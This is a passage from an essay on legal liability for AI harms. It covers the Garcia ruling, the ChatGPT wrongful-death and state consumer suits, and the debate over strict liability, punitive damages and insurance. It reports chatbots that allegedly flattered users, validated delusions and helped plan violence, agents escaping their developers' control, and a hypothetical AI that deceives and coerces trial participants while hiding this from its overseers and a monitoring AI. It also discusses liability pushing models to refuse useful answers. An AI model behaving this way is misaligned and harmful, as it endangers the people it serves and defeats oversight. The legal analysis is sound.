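The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at this stage. She reasoned that speech must express something, and the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on an opinion about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides what is hateful.

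*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory and points out that courts have long rejected similar claims against other media. The criticism has some force, because readers have an interest in receiving information whether or not a person chose each word, and a state free to censor everything a model writes could do great damage. But Conway left open whether the output was protected until there was evidence about how the system worked. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes the outcome partly to her uncertainty about a new technology.

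The defendants also argued that product liability didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products. Conway relied on an earlier Florida case in which the ride-hailing company Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver before a crash. The claim in that case concerned the app's design, not any idea it expressed. She likewise held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia alleged defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

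This distinction is useful but will sometimes be hard to apply. An age check is clearly a design feature. A tendency to agree with whatever a user believes resembles a design feature because it comes from training, but it appears only in the words the model writes.

On negligence, Conway rejected the argument that Character Technologies had a special relationship with Sewell, because it never had custody of him. But she found a duty under a broader Florida rule, which requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others to reduce the risk or take precautions if they can control it. The defendants had allegedly created such a risk by releasing the app. This duty requires no promise or statute, and it resembles the view that a developer's role comes from its activity.

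Conway also let Garcia pursue claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and negligence per se, which treats the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness. The statute in this case was a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Google's part and the settlement

The founders of Character Technologies had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started the company. Google later supplied it with specialised chips and computing services, and in August 2024 agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back to Google.

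Garcia called Google a component maker. Conway held that Google wouldn't be one merely because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing services. If she was right, these contributions could amount to substantial participation in building a defective product.

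Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google's research into the dangers of its models. It also requires substantial help. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Twitter didn't give terrorists such help merely by letting them use a service open to everyone, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to one customer. Google said in a statement quoted by ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

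This ruling gives upstream companies a reason to pay attention to what they know. A developer that publishes research for everyone faces little risk under it, but one that keeps giving specialised help to the maker of a product it knows is dangerous may be liable, even if another company's name is on the app.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes that the court then extended the deadline for dismissing the case while the settlement was pending. No jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can follow the order if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

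### What courts had decided by December 2026

The other suits against developers named here were at an early stage. Judges had ruled mostly on procedure, and no reported ruling settled whether OpenAI owed the injured person a duty.

| Case | Who was harmed, according to the suit | Reported decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A 14-year-old user | Most claims could proceed | Agreed settlement |
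| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A 16-year-old user | Coordinated with similar suits | Pending |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | A user's mother | Coordinated with similar suits | Pending |
| Stalking victim's suit against OpenAI | A user's former partner | Interim order on the user's account and chat logs | No final ruling reported |
| Florida State University shooting suits | People whom a user attacked | None on OpenAI's duty | Pending |
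| Florida's suit against OpenAI | The state's consumers and public | Returned to state court | Pending |
| Eight other states' suits | Consumers, especially children | None | Pending |

### Duties to users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note, and that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

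In its answer to the suit, OpenAI also pleads misuse, which is a recognised defence in product liability. But a suicidal boy isn't a wrongdoer like the thief who robbed the jeweller, and the person a safeguard was meant to protect can hardly lose that protection just by being in danger. The alleged flags matter more, because if OpenAI's software had identified this user as at risk, the company was no longer in the position of a car dealer with millions of anonymous customers.

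On 3 February, the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together *Raine* and 11 other suits under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it. The order put all the cases on hold until the court system assigned a judge to manage them, and in the meantime barred further argument about whether the complaints stated valid claims.

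The plaintiffs who requested coordination described eight of the suits in a memorandum that The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) calls partisan but potentially helpful. Five of the eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four claim negligence per se, and the memorandum cites California's criminal laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The plaintiffs blame design choices such as lasting memory for intimate details, displays of humanlike empathy, and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users).

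Nobody has proved these allegations. The defendants can argue that many people in distress use ChatGPT, so some will die whatever it does, and that some may have got help because of it. This makes causation difficult to prove in each case, and makes the records of what ChatGPT wrote and what OpenAI knew at the time unusually important.

OpenAI may argue, as Character Technologies did, that its chatbot is a service, not a product. If the California judge agrees, the plaintiffs will have to rely more on negligence claims, which require showing that OpenAI was careless. Conway's distinction would let them keep product claims about features such as memory.

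In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits of this kind, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Duties to strangers

ChatGPT allegedly contributed to the death of Suzanne Adams, who wasn't using it. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two resulting lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate is a plaintiff in a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that Adams was spying on him.

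OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state proceedings. He refused in April 2026 because the state cases wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on where the dispute could proceed and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

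Adams had a stronger moral claim to protection than a user in one respect, because she had accepted no terms of use and couldn't read or stop the conversations. The usual legal obstacle to liability is that another person chose to kill her. But if Soelberg acted on a delusion that ChatGPT had strengthened, the bank can argue that he didn't make the free and informed choice that Hart and Honoré require to break the causal chain from the chatbot to the killing.

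The Florida State University case is harder for the victims in this respect. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 campus shooting alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. She replied that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

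American law gives some support to OpenAI's argument about warnings. People generally have no legal duty to warn others about a third person's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist who finds a patient dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991. A chatbot company also has no medical training, serves far more people than any therapist, and would report many innocent users to the police if it treated every violent remark as a plan.

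A duty to warn is different from a duty not to help. Suppose a man asks a gunsmith when a campus is busiest and how to clear a jammed rifle. We can think the gunsmith shouldn't answer even if we doubt that he must call the university. The widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman, so OpenAI may have had a duty to make its model refuse even if it had no duty to warn anybody. Whether it breached that duty depends on the conversations. If the gunman asked only ordinary questions that thousands of students ask, refusing would have burdened those students for little benefit. If he revealed his purpose, OpenAI's claim that it couldn't have known is much weaker.

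The broad Florida rule in *Garcia* could help the widow because it covers foreseeable risks of harm to "others", who need not be customers. But Conway applied the rule to a user, and a court may hesitate to extend it to everyone a user might attack.

One court has already ordered an AI developer to take a precaution to protect a non-user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, just released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The interim order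 didn't decide what OpenAI owed her. It placed very little burden on OpenAI and honest users, since it affected one account and addressed one identified danger.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. If that is accurate, the case is much more like that of the payroll thief who announces his crime than that of the student in a programming lesson.

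### When a state sues

State attorneys general can usually enforce consumer law without proving that a company owed a duty of care to a particular victim. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous, and that OpenAI aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Florida relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance. It also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

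A federal judge sent the Florida suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state has a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026), a practising lawyer.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their lawsuits share lawyers and long passages of text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

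The main duty before the harm in these suits is therefore honesty. This makes the cases easier to bring, since a state can compare an advertisement with an internal test result without having to trace a death to a conversation. It also limits what the cases can achieve, because a company could avoid a claim about false assurances by giving fewer assurances, just as it could avoid a voluntary undertaking by publishing nothing. Claims of unfair practices and public nuisance don't have this weakness, because they concern the company's conduct itself.

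### Runaway agents and modified models

Almost all these lawsuits concern conversations. The eight states also cite the attack on Hugging Face and complain of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California's suit over the attack is the only one described here that is mainly about agents escaping their developer's control.

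Misalignment, broadly defined, comes up in court more often than this suggests. Shah and colleagues count a chatbot that flatters its users as misaligned, and the plaintiffs in the coordinated suits blame flattery for several deaths. If OpenAI's training rewarded agreement because users liked it, the training caused the flattery. But the plaintiffs don't have to prove what goals the model had. They can call the flattery a design defect, which is easier to explain to a jury.

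Few suits concern runaway agents, for practical reasons. The victims so far have mostly been companies, which can fix their servers and may prefer a private agreement to a public trial. They may also not know whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first. A bereaved family, by contrast, may have the whole conversation with the chatbot on a phone.

No plaintiff in these suits blames an outside party for modifying someone else's model and making it dangerous. Garcia's claim against Google comes closest, but she alleged that Google supplied technology and computing services, not that it retrained a finished model. The patient harmed by a retrained diagnostic tool would therefore have little American case law to rely on. She would first have to find out that someone had changed the model, and then persuade a court to apply the rules on component parts.

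## Whether liability can make developers take care in advance

The main argument for using liability to prevent harm is that a company expecting to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it, without anyone having to tell it how. The patient harmed by the university's retrained diagnostic tool might never win a lawsuit, but if the university had thought she could, it might have tested the tool properly.

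Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a filter that would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The expected loss is $5 million. Under strict liability the developer would bear that loss itself, so the filter is worth buying. Under negligence it would pay only if it had been careless, but by Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L, going without the filter is careless, since $2 million is less than $5 million. The developer should therefore buy the filter under either rule. (If a precaution reduces a danger without removing it, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability.)

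Hand proposed the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. In the formula's terms, the argument for liability assumes that the company will have to pay all of L whenever the harm occurs.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought liability works better if companies know more about the dangers than a regulator does. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone. Regulation works better if companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

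With general-purpose AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, or which developer's AI it was. And the worst harms would cost more than any developer could pay. Shavell thought that combining liability with regulation is often best in such cases.

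### Harm beyond a company's means

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.05%. Society's expected loss falls by

0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million

so Hand's formula requires the precaution. But a developer that can pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt expects to save

0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million

A developer that cared only about money would not spend $200 million to reduce its expected losses by $50 million. A start-up with $20 million would reduce its expected losses by only $10,000. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose, and even a company that rich would spend too little on preventing a catastrophe costing more than that. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $5 billion to society but only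 $200 million to the company.

This calculation probably understates the caution of real companies, because they also care about their reputations and their staff don't want to kill people. But each company acts on its own estimate of the danger, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the companies keenest to release a model may be those that most underestimate its risks. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company that believes nothing will go wrong.

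### Making near misses expensive

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that existing tort law can't deter catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, and wants to change it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes strict liability together with a new use of punitive damages, which are damages beyond compensation for the victim. Courts would award them when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked such a catastrophe.

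In his example, an AI system struggles to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces them into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this gives each a further $20 million.

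This makes developers pay after an event where the money can be collected, rather than after one where nobody could collect it. The jury also knows more than a regulator would have beforehand, because it has seen how the system failed.

Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these damages could cover harms 1,000 times larger than the largest that a company and its insurers could pay for. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they probably couldn't deter the most extreme risks.

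We can test this on the developer with $100 billion. Without the precaution, it has a 0.10% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, it should expect one near miss a year, and damages of $1 billion each time would make it bear the whole risk. If the precaution halves both near misses and catastrophes, it saves the developer $500 million a year, more than the $200 million it costs. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the developer should expect one a century, and each award would have to be $100 billion. That is everything the developer has, so if near misses were any rarer, it couldn't pay the award needed.

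These figures hold only if every near miss leads to a successful claim. If only one in ten does, each award must be ten times larger. Similarly, the $2 billion in the drug trial covers the full risk only if the deployment was certain to end in such a lawsuit.

A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent only the near misses. Suppose it could spend $20 million training its model not to commit small, easily noticed frauds, but the model remained just as likely to attempt a large one. The developer would save a large sum in punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil recognises this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the catastrophic risk are connected, so that a developer gains most from measures that reduce both. This is right in principle, but the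 jury would have to estimate that connection as well as the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody yet knows how to estimate either with confidence.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to one. Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios, and that punitive damages exist partly to correct for compensation that deters too little. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it couldn't remove a constitutional limit.

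### What insurance would add

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy its model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford, or if investors put up enough capital instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and strict liability for some of the harms AI causes.

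Insurance makes a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. In the trillion-dollar example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so an insurer that inspected the developer could offer a $500 million discount for a $200 million precaution. But no single insurer could pay out a trillion dollars. If the policy covered only $200 billion, the discount would be $100 million. The developer would also save $50 million on its own assets, but the total saving of $150 million would be less than the precaution costs.

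Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be poor at monitoring their customers and may refuse to cover risks that have no history to base a price on. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would therefore impose liability without fault only after asking what risk remains despite reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. For example, a sound investment recommended by an AI adviser can still lose money when the whole market falls. The adviser can't prevent that, and no insurer can spread the loss, because it affects everyone at once.

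Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could raise insurance costs so much that it harms the people it is supposed to protect. Compulsory insurance is still a good idea for the losses insurers can cover, but it won't make a developer take full account of a catastrophe.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks courts consider too narrow a range of choices in negligence cases. When a driver runs someone over, he points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Likewise, a developer that ran all the standard tests could release a model that nobody fully understands and probably owe nothing for the harm it did. Strict liability would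 make the developer consider whether to release the model at all. It would also reward the developer for inventing better safeguards, since each accident they prevented would save it money.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. I think Ramakrishnan is right about the law, but Weil's worry still has some force, because a jury may find it easier to fault a company for skipping a test than for a decision that every leading company has made.

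A more serious problem with strict liability is that developers receive only a small share of the value their models create. Suppose an answer about mixing two medicines is worth $10 to the person who asks, earns the developer 10 cents, and causes $1 of expected harm. Society gains a net $9 from the answer, but a strictly liable developer expects to lose 90 cents, so it has a reason to make its model refuse. Under negligence, the developer can keep providing the answer without being liable, because doing so is reasonable.

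Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a developer could take a general subsidy and still refuse to answer the question. The subsidy would have to depend on particular answers, which no government could administer. Weil also expects customers to pay higher prices for models they value. That may work for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but not for someone using a free chatbot.

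A narrower rule would avoid much of this problem. American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting or keeping a tiger, and Weil would add developing the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would agree. They have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, and the most recent summary of American tort law excludes common activities, and training powerful models may become one. A legislature could impose strict liability on these developers despite both limits.

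Even then, strict liability works poorly when the harm would bankrupt the company. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution would save the developer only $50 million in expected payments, because the developer would still lose everything if the catastrophe happened anyway. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would save its entire expected payment of $100 million. That incentive is stronger but still too weak for a precaution that costs $200 million.

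In another example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each choice would cost the company and society.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the harm | Company's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
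| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable company would choose the basic programme. A company liable only for negligence would choose the advanced programme if courts accepted it as reasonable care, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than an expected total of $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which is best for society. On these figures, that incentive would be too weak, because the company could do nothing and expect to lose only $100 million.

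Weil could fairly object that this tests strict liability alone, without the punitive damages and insurance he would add. He also argues that negligence requires too much proof of causation, because nobody can examine the inside of a model and determine whether a skipped test would have prevented the injury.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove that care would have prevented the harm when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. A judge could treat a skipped safety test the same way.

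### Products and employees

Ramakrishnan is open to applying product liability to AI, but only as a supplement to negligence. Product liability covers only commercial products, so it generally leaves out stolen models, models that hobbyists publish, and models that companies use only internally.

Product liability may also direct a jury's attention to the wrong things. Courts typically instruct jurors to compare a product's design with a safer alternative, but developers find a model's weights through training more than they design them. And if the company's staff failed to notice a criminal's suspicious requests, the model's design may not have been at fault.

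Product liability also developed mainly to protect consumers, who aren't always the people in danger. Ramakrishnan cites a suit by victims of a bomb made from fertiliser. The court rejected the claim because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a model that worked well for a hacker might not be defective, even if the hacker used it to harm other people.

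Under vicarious liability, the law would treat a model somewhat like an employee and hold the developer or user responsible for its wrongs. But if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger on an unrelated website, its developer could argue, as an employer might, that the fraud had nothing to do with the job. And once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, their copy no longer works for the developer, so the comparison with an employee doesn't fit.

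The rule could also excuse developers for their own mistakes. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat because it relied on a database that its developer had carelessly supplied. A careful person might have given the same answer with the same information. If the developer's liability depended on the model's carelessness, the developer might not be liable.

### Filling the gaps in negligence

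Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the basis for AI liability because it covers all these situations, but he thinks it needs two changes.

The duty of care should be wider. Suppose a careless developer releases a sales agent that cheats a customer, or a chatbot that talks to a child in a sexual way and causes severe distress. The victim could often sue a person who did these things, but may have no claim against anyone when an AI system does them, because the harm is purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". He proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

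He also considers extending the duty to behaviour that violates people's clear expectations of safety. That might have helped Geoffrey Fowler after the unwanted egg purchase, because OpenAI had led users to expect to be asked before checkout.

His other change would make negligence easier to prove. Courts have long let juries infer negligence from certain accidents. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't have to find out which worker let go of it. Similarly, if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

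The inference is reasonable when ordinary testing would probably have revealed the fault. It is weaker for a company like Cedar, which tested competently and missed a fault nobody could have found. Under the milder version, Cedar could show the jury its test results and might win. Ramakrishnan accepts that his proposal would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice. That seems worth accepting to spare bereaved families an expensive search through a company's records.

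### The incentive not to look

Neither change addresses developers' temptation not to look for dangers or disclose them, which is the problem that most worries Ramakrishnan. A record of careful testing may help a developer show reasonable care. But if the tests reveal a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the same record can help prove causation and justify punitive damages. Drug and car makers face this temptation too, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the results.

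Under strict liability, companies would still want to avoid evidence linking their models to an injury, and evidence of bad conduct would still tend to increase the damages. A developer might even publish a model's weights to make it harder for victims to trace an attack to the model than if the developer had kept logs of its use. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find the release careless.

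Weil's proposal for punitive damages could give developers another reason not to assess risks. The best evidence of how bad a near miss could have been will often be the developer's own risk assessment, so the jury would have less evidence against a company that never made one. His insurance requirement, however, would encourage testing, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hadn't run the tests.

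Lawsuits also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private litigation has helped start car recalls, and the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have made detailed allegations about hurried safety testing. But a lawsuit can only uncover records that exist. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks. This is a strong argument for making tests compulsory, because a developer that must run a test and report the result can't protect itself by remaining ignorant.

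### Standards and promises as evidence

Compulsory rules also help courts decide negligence claims. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts often treat breaking a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Falling short of industry standards also counts heavily against a defendant.

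Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Nobody will fine a developer for ignoring the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US government's standards institute, but a victim's lawyer can ask why the developer left out a precaution the guide recommends.

Following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. Kierans and colleagues cite Learned Hand's 1932 ruling that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though many tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Similarly, if every leading developer left its agents unmonitored during dangerous tests, a court could find all of them careless.

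A company's own promises can also be evidence. If a developer's policy tells staff to pause a test after a severe alarm, the developer will find it hard to argue later that it didn't know of the danger or that pausing was impractical. Voluntary commitments can therefore matter even when no regulator enforces them. But courts shouldn't treat every internal rule as a legal minimum, because companies would then have a reason to write weaker rules. Courts should instead let the jury hear about the broken promise and let the company explain it.

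Kierans and colleagues think thorough documentation benefits responsible developers, partly because research on nuclear security found that it can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They and Ramakrishnan, who argues that companies have reason to avoid creating records, can both be right, because good records help a company if they show it was careful and hurt it if they show it wasn't. But a company must decide whether to investigate before it knows what it will find. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of care.

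### Whether compliance should be an excuse

By default, American courts treat following a safety rule as evidence of care, which makes sense if breaking the rule is evidence of carelessness. But a company that followed every rule can still lose. Developers may reasonably complain that they have to satisfy a regulator first and then a jury that knows how things turned out. A law could give them more certainty by making compliance a complete defence.

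Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a regulatory compliance defence would reduce companies' incentive to do more than the rules require, and could keep safety practices from improving while the field is still learning what works. The case against the defence is especially strong under laws like California's, which mostly require a developer to follow its own safety plan. If following the plan were a complete defence, developers could avoid liability by meeting standards they wrote themselves.

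Kierans and colleagues are more sympathetic to such a bargain. They point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards and have a federal body certify them. Weil objects that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He also thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim of liability is to compensate victims, because a cap reduces the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

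It would be fairer to let the weight of compliance depend on the rule. Suppose a regulator examines a hospital agent, knowing everything its developer knows, and approves a particular safeguard against leaks of patients' records. If a leak happens anyway, the developer should have a strong, perhaps complete, defence. It should have no such defence if it hid a test result from the regulator, or if the agent harmed patients by changing their prescriptions, a danger the regulator never considered.

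Liability remains useful once regulation is in place. It compensates victims and applies to dangers that no rule covers. It also makes breaking a rule more expensive, which matters most when a regulator is unlikely to notice. Because many courts decide the cases, companies may find them harder to influence than a single agency.

But lawsuits can take years, and they may never reach a company like Birch, which skipped its test and happened to hurt nobody. A regulator that knew about the $200 million precaution against the trillion-dollar catastrophe could require it, however little the developer had to lose. A developer whose hospital agent might do $5 million of damage can afford to pay and knows the system better than any inspector, so the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to make that developer careful.
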